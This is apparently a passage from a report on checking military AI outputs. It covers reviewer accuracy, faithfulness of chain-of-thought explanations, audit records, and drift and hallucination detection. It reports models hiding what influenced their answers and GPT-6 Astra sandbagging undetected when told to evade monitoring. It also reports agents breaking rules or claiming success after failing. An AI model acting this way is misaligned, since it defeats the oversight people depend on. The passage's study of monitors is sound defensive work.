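Experts reviewing long documents can miss errors in their own field. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw, although GPT-4 could identify it. The experiment concerned academic papers, however, and a single flaw may have been unusually hard to see. To test whether fluent writing affects how many errors reviewers catch, an experiment could put the same errors into polished and rough versions of a report and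 compare how many reviewers found in each.

### Training, delayed advice and forced justification

The West Point results are encouraging for training, but they can't show that training caused the difference. A fairer test would assign officers at random to take a course now or six months later, then give both groups the same mix of correct and incorrect outputs.

A course's content may matter more than its length. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) describes a re-analysis of the 74 papers behind the 2024 study by Vaccaro and colleagues. Most of the experiments left out features that help people learn, such as telling participants afterwards whether their decisions were right. People and AI together tended to do better in the experiments that gave this feedback. The researchers call the result tentative, and those experiments may have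 differed in other ways.

Practice without feedback could even have the wrong effect. At DASH-3, operators came to trust the tools more as they used them. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen said her trust grew because some outputs were "about 80% solutions". She may have been right to trust them as a starting point, but growing trust doesn't show that operators got better at finding the missing 20%. A unit could give reviewers feedback by telling them each week which errors they had missed, including the seeded ones.

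Delayed advice means that reviewers answer before seeing the model's answer, as in the review procedure above. Every participant in both aircraft experiments also answered first, so the experiments can't show how much the delay helped. Wrong advice still persuaded many participants to abandon a right answer, so the delay isn't enough by itself. A reviewer who writes "about 5,500 litres" without much confidence may still accept the model's 4,600. The unit could require a reviewer whose estimate differs from the model's by more than 10% to recalculate the figure from the register before changing their mind.

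Forced justification requires reviewers to give a reason for approving an output. Kahn and colleagues cite Romeo and Conti (2025) for the finding that the most effective designs get people to think critically and verify the AI's answer independently. A written justification could do this, but only if the reviewer has to look something up. Otherwise, a reviewer could write "The plan appears sound" without checking anything, or copy the tool's own reasoning. A better form would ask for the forecast cloud cover at the target and the weapon's sensor type. A reviewer who filled in both would have a good chance of noticing the mistake from DASH-2.

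Participants in the aircraft experiments were not asked for justifications, so a unit that adopts this form should test it. If reviewers now accept 18% of wrong outputs and the unit hopes to halve that to 9%, it would need to compare a group that uses the form with one that does not, and each group would need about 220 wrong outputs to give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If 3% of real outputs are wrong, each group would have to review more than 7,000 outputs. With planted errors, 22 reviewers in each group could see 10 errors each, although the unit would need somewhat more reviewers if some are much better than others.

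### When a human check makes a stronger system worse

Claude told Breaking Defense that a human would have to stay in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to check that plans would work and to make the decision. Results from Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that this could make outcomes worse when the AI is better at the task than the person checking it. Kahn and colleagues mention a case from 1988, when the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

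Much depends on what a reviewer may do with a plan they don't like. Replacing it with their own plan puts the reviewer's planning ability in place of the tool's. Holding it back only prevents one plan from going ahead. Suppose reviewers catch 75% of bad plans, wrongly reject 5% of good ones, and write valid plans themselves 48% of the time, as the crews did in DASH-3. For 1,000 plans from each of two tools, the results would be:

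| What happens to rejected plans | Valid plans from the weaker tool | Valid plans from the stronger tool |
|---|---|---|
| No human review | 70% | 97% |
| The reviewer replaces them | 79% | 95.6% |
| The reviewer holds them back | 90% of the 740 that remain | 99.2% of the 929 that remain |

The same reviewers improve the weaker tool's results whichever they do. With the stronger tool, replacing plans makes the results slightly worse, because the reviewers reject about 49 good plans in order to catch about 23 bad ones, and about half of their replacements fail. Replacement helps only if

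*e* × *d* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × (1 − *h*)

where *e* is the tool's error rate, *d* is the reviewers' detection rate, *f* is their false alarm rate and *h* is how often their own plans are valid. The left side is the share of outputs that they repair and the right side is the share that they spoil. With the numbers above, the tool has to be wrong more than 6.7% of the time before replacement is worthwhile. If the reviewers wrongly rejected only 1% of good plans, the threshold would fall to 1.4%, and they would improve even the stronger tool's results.

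Holding a plan back does little harm when the tool offers 10 options for each problem, because the commander can choose another. It doesn't work if all 10 share a fault, such as ignoring the clouds. It also doesn't work when waiting is dangerous, for example when a missile is approaching, so the unit has to decide in advance which actions the system may take in those situations.

The stronger tool's 97% could also be wrong for a different situation. The company had prepared the data for DASH-3, and a tool that receives a badly formatted list of weapons in wartime may do much worse. Someone who notices that the list is out of date can prevent a failure that the trial did not include. This is a good reason to keep people involved even where they perform worse than the tool on average, but their role should be to check the inputs and the situation rather than second-guess every choice of weapon.

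The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues gives some support for dividing the work this way. In it, people and AI did better together when each handled different parts of a task, although the researchers warn that this comparison doesn't prove cause and effect. In a headquarters, the tool could generate the options, fixed rules could reject any option that uses an infrared weapon under heavy cloud, and an officer could judge the risk to civilians and whether the plan serves the commander's purpose.

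There are also reasons besides accuracy to require human approval. Vaccaro and colleagues note that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation, and the relevant question is then how much AI improves on people alone. A commander who approves a strike is responsible for it, even if the software has a higher success rate. But the commander still has to know whether the review makes bad strikes less likely.

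A unit can test whether its reviewers improve on the tool's plans by keeping both versions each time a reviewer overrules the tool. Someone who doesn't know which version is which later judges both, using the actual outcome or a simulator. If the reviewer's version is better in 30 of 40 cases, the unit has good reason to let reviewers replace plans. If it is better in only 10, reviewers should instead hold doubtful plans back and ask a specialist. The unit also needs to judge a sample of the plans that reviewers approved, to find errors they missed.

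## Requiring explanations and records

An explanation can help a reviewer find an error before approving an output, and a record can help an investigator find the cause of an error the reviewer missed. A unit that asks only for "explainable AI" may get neither, because a supplier could meet that requirement with a paragraph the model writes about itself. The unit has to specify the kind of explanation it wants, who will use it and what they should be able to check.

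### Kinds of explanation

Suppose a model drafts an intelligence summary predicting that enemy tanks will cross a river by its northern bridge. The unit could ask for several kinds of explanation:

| Kind | Example | What a reader can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source citation | A link to an engineers' report on the bridge | Whether the passage supports the claim | Whether the model used the passage |
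| Influential inputs | The prediction changes when software removes the report | Whether the output depends on the report | Whether it should |
| Stated reasoning | The steps the model wrote before answering | Whether the argument makes sense | Whether the argument led to the answer |
| Constraints that ruled out alternatives | The southern bridge carries 20 tonnes and the tanks weigh 45 | Whether that alternative really fails | Whether the software missed other alternatives |
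| Internal states | A pattern in the model's calculations that researchers associate with the bridge | Whether changing the pattern changes the output | Whether the pattern means what the researchers think |

Software finds influential inputs by removing or altering one document at a time and running the model again. This can miss an influence that two documents share. If two reports both give a bridge's weight limit, removing either one may not change the output. Testing pairs would solve this, but 14 documents make 91 pairs, and each test needs several runs because the model's wording varies between runs.

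Internal states are the numbers a model calculates between receiving its input and producing its output. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether, for example, the input mentions a bridge. If the probe works, the information is present in the model, but the model may not be using it. To find out, researchers have to alter the numbers and see whether the output changes. This work requires specialist skills and access to the model's internals, so it suits a developer better than an analyst who is short of time.

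### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can sound plausible without being faithful, which means accurately describing what produced the output. Suppose an analyst asks a model to predict where a crossing will take place and mentions that the commander expects it in the north. The model predicts a northern crossing and gives the strength of the bridge there as its reason. If it predicts a southern crossing whenever the analyst leaves out the remark about the commander, the remark influenced the answer. An explanation that mentions only the bridge is then unfaithful, even if the bridge is a good reason to expect a northern crossing.

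An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. If a model gives a complete calculation and the reader confirms every step, it doesn't matter whether the model reached its answer that way. Faithfulness matters more for predictions and other judgements that nobody can fully check, because the reader may rely on the explanation to judge whether the model had good grounds for its answer.

Researchers often test faithfulness by planting a hint, such as a note that an expert favours answer B. They compare the answers with and without the hint, then calculate:

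*disclosure rate = influenced answers that mention the hint ÷ all influenced answers*

For example, if the hint changes 40 answers and the model mentions it in 10 of them, the disclosure rate is 25%.

### How often models disclose what influenced them

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. This text often leaves out important influences on the answer, so it is not a complete record of how the model reached it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, but finds that the result depends on the wording of the hint and on who or what judges the answers. It also describes an experiment in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable models without this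 kind of reasoning, but that experiment used only hints in which someone suggests an answer.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints such as "I should avoid Lincoln" directly into models' chains of thought. With extreme hints, the share of DeepSeek-R1's answers that contained the expected item fell from 99.7% to 26.4%, so the inserted text clearly had an effect. But the model disclosed the influence of extreme hints only 5.1% of the time, and that of more plausible hints 35.3% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, the rates were 1.0% and 14.2%.

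DeepSeek-R1 disclosed what influenced its answers between about 5% and 75% of the time, depending on the test. A unit therefore can't use a published rate to predict how often a model will disclose such influences in the unit's own work. The unit could instead add a misleading remark to some of its requests and count how often the model's explanation mentions the remark.

Someone who reads only the final answer may miss even more. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the chain of thought with the visible answer in 10,506 cases where one of 12 models gave the wrong answer suggested by a hint. The two diverged in 55.4% of cases, and the rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. The researchers counted all these cases as influenced by the hint, but it probably had no effect in some of them, since some models may have made the same mistake without it. Even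 so, the results are a good reason to store the chain of thought, when it is available, as well as the answer.

Newer models are not necessarily easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a person or program can detect a model's misbehaviour, here by reading its chain of thought. Monitorability differs from faithfulness because a model may accurately report some of its reasons but omit the one a monitor needs.

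OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decrease in monitorability under ordinary conditions to shorter, less informative chains of thought. Monitorability mostly recovered when the chains were longer, though it stayed lower in a few tests. In one test on health questions, Astra's final answers mentioned a planted influence more often than Sol's did. A unit could therefore choose a setting that makes the model reason longer on work that someone will audit, but it would have to pay for the extra computing and test whether the longer text was more informative.

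Astra was also better at controlling what appeared in its chain of thought. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid complex reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and reports that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI ran these tests on its own model. Even so, it concluded that auditors need methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

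Future designs could make the chain of thought less useful. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its calculation without producing text. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

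### Do explanations help people reject wrong answers?

DARPA studied this question before modern chatbots existed, in an explainable AI programme (XAI) that it planned in 2015 and ran from 2017 to 2021. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe its aim as AI systems that users could understand and "appropriately" trust. Some of the eleven development teams built models that were easier to interpret, while others built a simpler model that approximated a complex one. The simpler model's explanation can be easy to follow but wrong where the two models differ.

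About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, 1,900 of them guided by a researcher. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a presentation by Matt Turek, the programme's manager, lists the main findings. People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. However, the effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse.

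In one of the studies, an AI system checked chest images for collapsed lungs and explained its decisions by showing similar images. Radiologists became better at predicting what the system would decide than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. This could help someone judge when to trust the system without helping them make a better diagnosis.

The programme's tools were also useful to developers. One technique checked whether an image classifier was using the right part of a picture, and increased its accuracy on aircraft from 87.5% to 88.9%. Another helped people find triggers that an attacker had hidden in a classifier. As of September 2020, a person using this tool did better than automated systems alone. These results come mostly from image classifiers and other older systems, so they may not apply to language models that generate fluent explanations of their outputs.

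Earlier experiments had found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested their suggestion that this happens because people skip an explanation when checking it takes about as much effort as doing the task themselves.

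The researchers ran five studies in which 731 people had to choose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, usually set to be right 80% of the time, suggested an exit, and the researchers measured how often people accepted its wrong suggestions. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

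Highlighting the path made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but it led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions in mazes of 50 by 50. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information as the highlighted path but were much harder to follow. People who received them accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who received no explanation.

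In a later test, the researchers coloured the path blue after it went through a wall. None of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion, but with so few people, the true rate could still be as high as about 18%. Paying 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent also made people accept fewer wrong suggestions. If an AI is wrong one time in five and checking always reveals the right answer, a check is worth an average of 10 cents at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one.

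These results support the claim that explanations help when they make checking easier, but they don't show that explanations help only for this reason. The medium mazes are a partial exception, because the highlighted path should have saved some effort there too. The experiment also made errors unusually easy to see, because the path always showed where the AI went wrong. A language model has no equivalent, and its output may include a sensible reason for a false claim.

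In an intelligence summary, a link that opens the right paragraph of a source resembles the highlighted path, while a page of the model's reasoning resembles the written directions. If links cut the time to check each claim from five minutes to one, a reviewer could check 40 claims in 40 minutes instead of more than three hours. Links don't help reviewers find omissions, because they only lead to sources for claims the model included.

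A unit could test whether explanations help reviewers by planting errors in AI-generated summaries. Some reviewers would get only the summary, others would also get a written rationale, and others would get links to the source passages instead. The unit should measure how often reviewers accept wrong claims and reject correct ones, how long they take and how confident they are. If the rationale makes reviewers more confident but doesn't help them catch more errors, the unit should leave it out.

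### Explaining a route made by a separate planner

The lunar rover assistant described earlier, from *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, explains plans made by conventional software, so people can check its explanations more directly.

The planner starts with ten possible drilling sites, chosen for their scientific value and for how uncertain that value is. It compares all 720 ways to visit three of them in order and picks the fastest feasible one. To account for the rover's uncertain speed, it then uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible journeys and concentrates on the most promising ones. Drilling takes 5.5 hours at each site, which leaves 7.5 of the 24 hours for everything else. The planner uses any spare time for detours that let the rover survey more ground.

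NASA's existing planning software uses similar methods, but its results don't show directly how a route serves the scientists' goals. With the assistant, a scientist can ask why the rover doesn't visit the sites in another order, and the model can have the planner try that order. If the new route breaks the 24-hour limit, as in the earlier example, the explanation is that the limit rules it out, and anyone with the planner can repeat the calculation.

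The researchers wrote 115 questions and ran each one four times on several versions of the assistant. The full assistant had 90.9% of its claims supported, compared with 56.1% for GPT-5.4 with instructions about how to answer but no tools or documents, and 26.7% for GPT-5.4 with only the question. The rate more than tripled between the question alone and the full assistant, a gain of about 64 percentage points, though the paper calls it "a nearly 65% improvement".

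The full assistant used all the expected tools with the right settings in only 46.8% of its answers, but the researchers note that it could reach a correct answer in a different way. They scored the answers but did not test whether scientists who used the assistant chose better routes or noticed more planning errors.

The assistant was also less reliable when scientists asked how or why the planner did something. When the researchers asked in several ways how the planner weighs the amount of ice against uncertainty, the assistant sometimes gave the right formula and sometimes said that uncertainty was only a tiebreaker. The 90.9% figure therefore reflects how well the assistant reported the planner's results and the mission documents, and is weaker evidence of whether it understood the planner's method.

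The researchers could recognise the false answer because the planner's formula was in its code. If a language model had chosen the route itself, nobody could have looked up how it weighed ice against uncertainty. When a user asks such a model to explain its choice, it generates more text, which may not describe the calculations behind that choice. With a separate planner, a false explanation can mislead a scientist but can't change the route, and someone can check it against the code, the data and a new run.

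The planner's route could still be wrong if the ice map is wrong. The arrangement also works only for problems that conventional software can solve, such as planning fuel deliveries, and not for predicting an enemy's intentions.

### A sample requirement for an intelligence summary

An intelligence summary therefore needs links to evidence instead of a planner's calculations. A unit could require the following:

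1. Every factual claim links to the exact passage that supports it, including the document's version.
2. Every inference carries the label "inference" and lists the claims on which it depends.
3. The software records the model's exact version and settings, the full prompt, and every document it supplied to the model.
4. The software saves the model's original draft and every later edit, with the editor's name and the time.
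5. A named person approves the final text, and the record shows which version they approved.
6. Neither the model nor the people who use it can change the record.

The software should collect this information itself, because a model's own list of the documents it read is another output that someone has to verify. The software should also test each link, and a person should check a sample of the linked passages.

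The label "inference" shows readers which statements go beyond the evidence. "The northern bridge can carry 60-tonne vehicles" is a factual claim, while "the tanks will probably cross there" is an inference from the bridge's limit and the tanks' weight. If someone later corrects the limit, the unit can find the predictions that depended on it.

The unit can store the model's chain of thought as a lead for investigators but shouldn't accept it as proof of what caused an error.

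### Using the record to trace an error

Suppose the unit publishes its summary on 11 March. Two days later, a patrol reports that the northern bridge can carry only 40 tonnes, so the 45-tonne tanks can't use it. An investigator could trace the error like this:

1. **Compare the published summary with the model's draft.** The draft also gave a limit of 60 tonnes, so no editor introduced the number.
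2. **Open the passage that the model read.** It comes from an engineers' report of 3 March, which also gives 60 tonnes, so the model copied the number correctly.
3. **Look for a newer version.** The engineers lowered the limit to 40 tonnes on 9 March after a flood. The record shows that the software supplied the old report anyway.
4. **Find out why.** The software updates its collection of documents once a week and had last done so on 7 March.
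5. **Search for other affected work.** Six more summaries used the old report, so the unit warns their readers and reassesses every inference that depended on the bridge.
6. **Repeat the request with the new report.** If the model gives 40 tonnes in all 20 runs, the diagnosis is probably right, although it could still make a mistake in up to about 14% of runs.

The same steps would reveal other causes. If the passage had given 40 tonnes, that would mean the model had misread it. If none of the documents had mentioned a limit, the model must have invented the number. If the draft had been correct, an editor must have introduced the mistake. Without a record, the unit might have blamed a hallucination and replaced the model while the software kept supplying old reports.

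The investigator may still not learn why a model misread a passage. If the chain of thought mentions another document, the investigator can remove that document and run the request again. A consistent change in the answer would be better evidence of the document's influence than the model's own explanation.

### Classified material and closed models

Records are harder to manage when the sources are classified. If a summary draws on 14 documents and one is top secret, the unit may have to protect the whole record at that level. Even the prompts can be sensitive, since a collection of them shows what commanders want to know. Some readers of the summary won't have permission to open the passages that support it.

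One solution is to keep the full record on the more secure network and give each claim in the released summary a reference number. A reviewer with the right clearance checks the passages, and other readers can see that the review took place. Those readers have to rely on the reviewer, but if they doubt a claim, they can send back its reference number. The unit also needs to give an investigator access in advance, because waiting weeks for permission could leave other summaries uncorrected.

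Storage is a smaller problem. If a unit produces 100 summaries a day and each uses 14 documents of 2 megabytes, saving every copy would take about a terabyte a year. Many summaries will use the same documents, so the unit can store each version once and record its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that can be used to detect later changes. Staff time is likely to cost more. If labelling inferences and correcting links adds 10 minutes to each summary, the unit would need almost 17 extra hours of work a day.

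Suppliers of closed commercial models don't let customers examine the models' internals, and may show them only a summary of the chain of thought, which can leave out something in the full text. If the supplier withdraws the version that made an error, an investigator can't repeat the request under the same conditions. The buyer can ask for a contract that requires the supplier to identify each version exactly, give notice of changes and keep old versions available for a fixed period.

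A unit could avoid some of these problems by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Anyone can download the internal numbers (weights) of such a model, so the unit could keep the same version for years and let specialists examine it. But it would have to maintain the system itself, and the model might make more mistakes than the best commercial one.

Most of the sample requirement works with either kind of model. The prompts, documents, drafts, edits and approvals pass through the unit's own software, so the unit can record them without the supplier's help. To test which inputs influenced an answer, the unit only needs to be able to change the request and run it again.

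## Detecting drift and anomalies in operation

Records help a unit trace an error after someone finds it, but the unit also has to notice when a system that used to work starts to fail. In the fuel example, a clerk saw that the model and the spreadsheet disagreed on 9% of estimates instead of 2%. Engineers call this kind of change drift. An anomaly is a single output, action or measurement that doesn't fit the usual pattern.

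A unit can re-test the model on cases with known answers, monitor the model's live outputs and actions, or monitor the vehicle or operation that those outputs affect. Each method misses faults that another can find:

| Monitoring | What people or software compare | A fault it can find | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-testing | Answers to fixed cases before and after a change | A new model version that misreads tables | Trouble with a kind of document that isn't among the cases |
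| Monitoring the model | Live outputs and actions with the usual pattern | An agent that opens files it has never needed | A false answer that the model gives every time |
| Monitoring the mission | Measurements with predictions | A battery that drains too fast after a command | A harmful command that nobody has sent yet |

### Re-testing and the "quality assurance sentinel"

The supplier may replace a model with a new version without any action by the unit, and a colleague may edit the prompt sent with every request. Re-testing means running the same set of cases, which software engineers call a regression test set, after each such change and at regular intervals.

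Levinson (2025), in *How to Keep Generative AI from Crashing in Combat*, proposes making one person in each small team responsible for detecting drift and anomalies. Levinson, a US Space Force officer who used to run technology companies, calls this person the "quality assurance sentinel". The sentinel has to know the team's subject well but doesn't need to understand algorithms.

The sentinel first agrees with supervisors on what counts as success, then builds a set of about 20 to 50 test cases for each use. Every new version of the model or prompt has to go through these cases. The sentinel scores the answers for accuracy, invented facts, speed, relevance, clarity and tone, and keeps the scores in a shared spreadsheet. A version-control system stores every edit to the prompts, so the team can return to an earlier version if quality falls. At a weekly meeting, the sentinel reports the red,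 amber or green rating for each use.

The plan is cheap, and a team could start it with software it already has, but Levinson does not report a trial of it. His evidence is his experience in business. In one example, an analyst at his company caught new slang that Chinese internet users had adopted to get past censors, which the company's models had missed or misread. This is a good argument for having an expert read live data but a weaker one for fixed cases, because a set written before the slang appeared could not have included it.

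The sentinel would also have too much to do. Levinson wants this person to validate every output the team uses in a briefing or sends to others. If each output takes five minutes and the sentinel spends 45 minutes of every hour checking, one person could approve 72 outputs in an eight-hour day and would have no time left for testing. A more realistic arrangement would be for the sentinel to run the tests while other reviewers approve the outputs.

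### How small a decline can 50 cases show?

Fifty cases are too few to detect a moderate decline reliably. If a model's accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, it would get an average of 45 cases right before the change and 40 afterwards. If the two runs were independent samples, a standard test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect this fall only about 30% of the time. With 20 cases per run, it would detect the fall about 14% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the unit would need about 200 cases per run.

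Comparing the runs case by case can do better, because both contain the same questions. The unit counts only the answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If six answers changed and all got worse, the unit would have good evidence of a decline, since six changes would all go the same way by chance only about 3% of the time. In the best case, where no answer improves, this comparison would detect the 10-point fall about 38% of the time. If the unit tests only for declines, five changes, all for the worse, are enough, and the detection rate rises to about 57%.

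A net loss of five answers is weaker evidence of decline when some answers improved. If seven got worse and two got better, a result at least that bad would happen by chance about 9% of the time.

The changed answers are also worth reading. If all five involve two-page vehicle registers, the unit has probably found the fault, regardless of the statistical result. The sentinel should first run those five cases several more times to rule out chance.

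These comparisons require a fixed set of cases, which gradually stops resembling the unit's real work. The unit can keep the original 50 cases and add a second set each month from errors reviewers recently corrected.

### Semantic entropy

Software can monitor live answers for made-up details, without knowing the right answers, by asking the model the same question several times. Made-up details often change from one answer to the next. Counting different wordings would overstate the disagreement, because "60 tonnes" and "the limit is 60 tonnes" mean the same thing.

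Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this problem by measuring disagreement between meanings. Their method has three steps:

1. The software asks the model the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers to each question.
2. A language model sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each one implies the other.
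3. The software works out the share of answers in each group, *p*, and adds up the groups:

*semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p*

Suppose a model gives ten answers about the load limit of a bridge. Seven mean 60 tonnes, two mean 40 and one means 50. The semantic entropy is −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1), or about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and about 2.30 if all ten differed. The unit chooses a threshold, and the software flags any answer whose entropy is above it. This simpler version of the method only counts answers, while the standard version also uses the probabilities the model gave to its words.

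To check a long report, the software splits it into claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and has the model answer each question three more times. A report with 40 claims would need at least 120 extra answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a way to get the same performance with 41% fewer answers on average.

Researchers usually score these detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a method that did not account for meaning.

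Semantic entropy did worse on a later model, GPT-4o-mini. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested it on the model's answers to eight sets of questions in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, and it scored 0.53 to 0.65. Their own method scored 0.62 to 0.74. It needs only one answer per question, and measures how evenly the model spread its probabilities over the possible next words as it wrote. However, they calibrated and tested their method on the same answers, and used another language model to decide which answers were wrong.

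Combining more signals doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) describes a detector that uses 36 signals, some based on consistency. It caught 66%, 69% and 88% of hallucinations on three sets of questions, but at a false alarm rate of up to 30%.

### Why consistent errors escape

Semantic entropy can't detect a mistake that the model repeats every time. In the bridge example from the previous section, the software kept supplying an old report by engineers that gave a limit of 60 tonnes. A model that read the report correctly would answer "60 tonnes" ten times out of ten, so the entropy would be 0. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and claim to detect only errors that vary at random.

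Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the effect. They called an error consistent if a model's main answer and 15 further answers all had the same wrong meaning. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on consistent ones, which is no better than guessing and sometimes worse. The low scores follow partly from the definition, since a consistent error has almost no entropy and some correct answers have more. More worryingly, larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more. If this pattern continues, comparing a model's answers with each other will catch a smaller share of mistakes as models grow.

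A second model can help catch errors that one model makes consistently. Of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6%. The earlier finding that models often share wrong answers can still be true, because that study looked only at questions both models got wrong, while the 9.6% is measured against a set that includes questions Llama got right.

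Tan and colleagues had one model read another model's answers, then trained a probe on the reading model's internal states to predict which answers were wrong. On one set of consistent errors, this probe scored 0.874 by itself, compared with 0.825 for a probe on the model that wrote the answers. A unit could therefore use an open-weight model to monitor a closed one, if it had enough verified answers to train the probe.

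A capable second model may be able to detect hallucinations without a probe. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested detectors on reviews of scientific papers, and Claude Opus 4.7 caught 85% of the hallucinations with a false alarm rate of 0.3%. The test included only 20 real hallucinations, so the true detection rate could plausibly be from 62% to 97%.

One false statement in a long text can also make later false statements look more certain. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that semantic entropy was about 30% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run. The claims that followed were also nearly four times as common as the first ones. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its semantic entropy tests covered only small models. If the result holds more widely, an alarm about one sentence is a good reason to check the sentences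 after it.

### Unusual inputs and actions

Software can also flag requests and documents that differ from those the model usually handles, since the model is more likely to fail on them. It may check whether a language model assigns a low probability to a text, or measure how far the text's internal representation is from those of ordinary texts. For example, a legal contract might trigger an alarm if it is sent to a maintenance agent that has processed only repair records.

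Detecting unusual inputs works best alongside another method, because an unusual input isn't necessarily harmful. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) combined it with a guard model, which is trained to recognise harmful behaviour. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the guard model on its own caught 38.8% of the misbehaviour, and adding two measures of unusual input raised this to 44.8%.

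The order of an agent's actions is another signal. The brake-pad agent normally reads the maintenance records, opens the parts catalogue and places an order. If it requests a personnel file after opening the catalogue, or tries the same blocked address 20 times, software can flag the sequence even if each step is valid by itself.

*StepShield* (2026) compared ways to detect agents that break their rules. A language model that judged each action caught 95.4% of the rule-breaking agents, with a false alarm rate of 5.6%. A monitor that matched fixed patterns caught 86% but also flagged 78% of the harmless runs, so its alerts would be of little use.

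*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested ways to detect agents that report success when they have failed. A simple statistical detector caught 72% of these cases when it flagged 10% of all runs, although half of its flags were false. The best language model judge caught only 13% with the same number of flags. A unit should therefore try both kinds of monitor on its own logs before choosing one.

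### Monitoring the mission with telemetry

Telemetry can reveal the effects of a bad command that passed every other check. The simplest detectors raise an alarm when a value leaves a fixed range, for example when a battery's charge falls below 30%. They would miss an unusual drop to 45% in a battery that normally falls only to 60% while the satellite is in the Earth's shadow.

NASA's Telemanom, published in 2018, handles such cases with a neural network that learns from past telemetry to predict each measurement. The software subtracts its prediction from the actual measurement, smooths the errors over time, and flags those that are far above their recent level. For example, if its predictions of a battery's temperature are usually within half a degree, it flags an error that stays at three degrees. An optional step called pruning then discards the weaker flags.

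Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024), in *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, tested an adapted Telemanom and other detectors on real telemetry from two missions. Engineers had marked 844 events in more than 1.5 billion measurements. The results for the adapted Telemanom on the first mission show how much depends on pruning and on the number of channels, which are separate streams of measurements:

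| Test on the first mission | Share of events found | Share of detections that were real |
|---|---|---|
| Six channels, no pruning | 89% | 15% |
| Six channels, with pruning | 42% | 99.9% |
| All channels, no pruning | 95% | 0.7% |
| All channels, with pruning | 87% | 5% |

With pruning on all channels, about 19 of every 20 detections were false. On all channels of the second mission, a much simpler detector based on standard deviations found about as many events as the pruned Telemanom, and 20% of its detections were real, compared with 6% of Telemanom's. Kotowski and colleagues mostly used standard settings, so engineers who tuned the detectors for one spacecraft could probably get better results.

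Many of the detections counted as "real" are harmless events, because the scores also count unusual but planned changes such as manoeuvres and resets. These made up 613 of the second mission's 644 events. No detector could accurately pick out the nine actual anomalies in that mission's test data. Kotowski and colleagues recommend work on detectors that can learn to recognise such planned events and stop raising alarms about them.

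One dataset treats a reset as normal if someone commanded it and as an anomaly if nobody did. That rule would be risky if a model writes the commands, because the effects of a faulty command would also count as normal. Comparing the telemetry with a digital twin's prediction for each command would be safer. If the twin predicted that a manoeuvre would use 4% of the battery and it used 9%, the operators should hold the next command.

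They would still be too late to stop the first one, and might not detect its effects until the satellite's next contact. On the ground, comparing the fuel convoys actually use with the model's estimates would likewise reveal a bad estimate only after the trucks had left.

### How many alarms are real

So many of a detector's alarms are false mostly because real faults are rare. With the rates from the earlier example of a whole department (1% of outputs wrong, 80% detection and 5% false alarms), a detector raises 8 real alarms and about 50 false ones for every 1,000 outputs, so about one alarm in seven is real.

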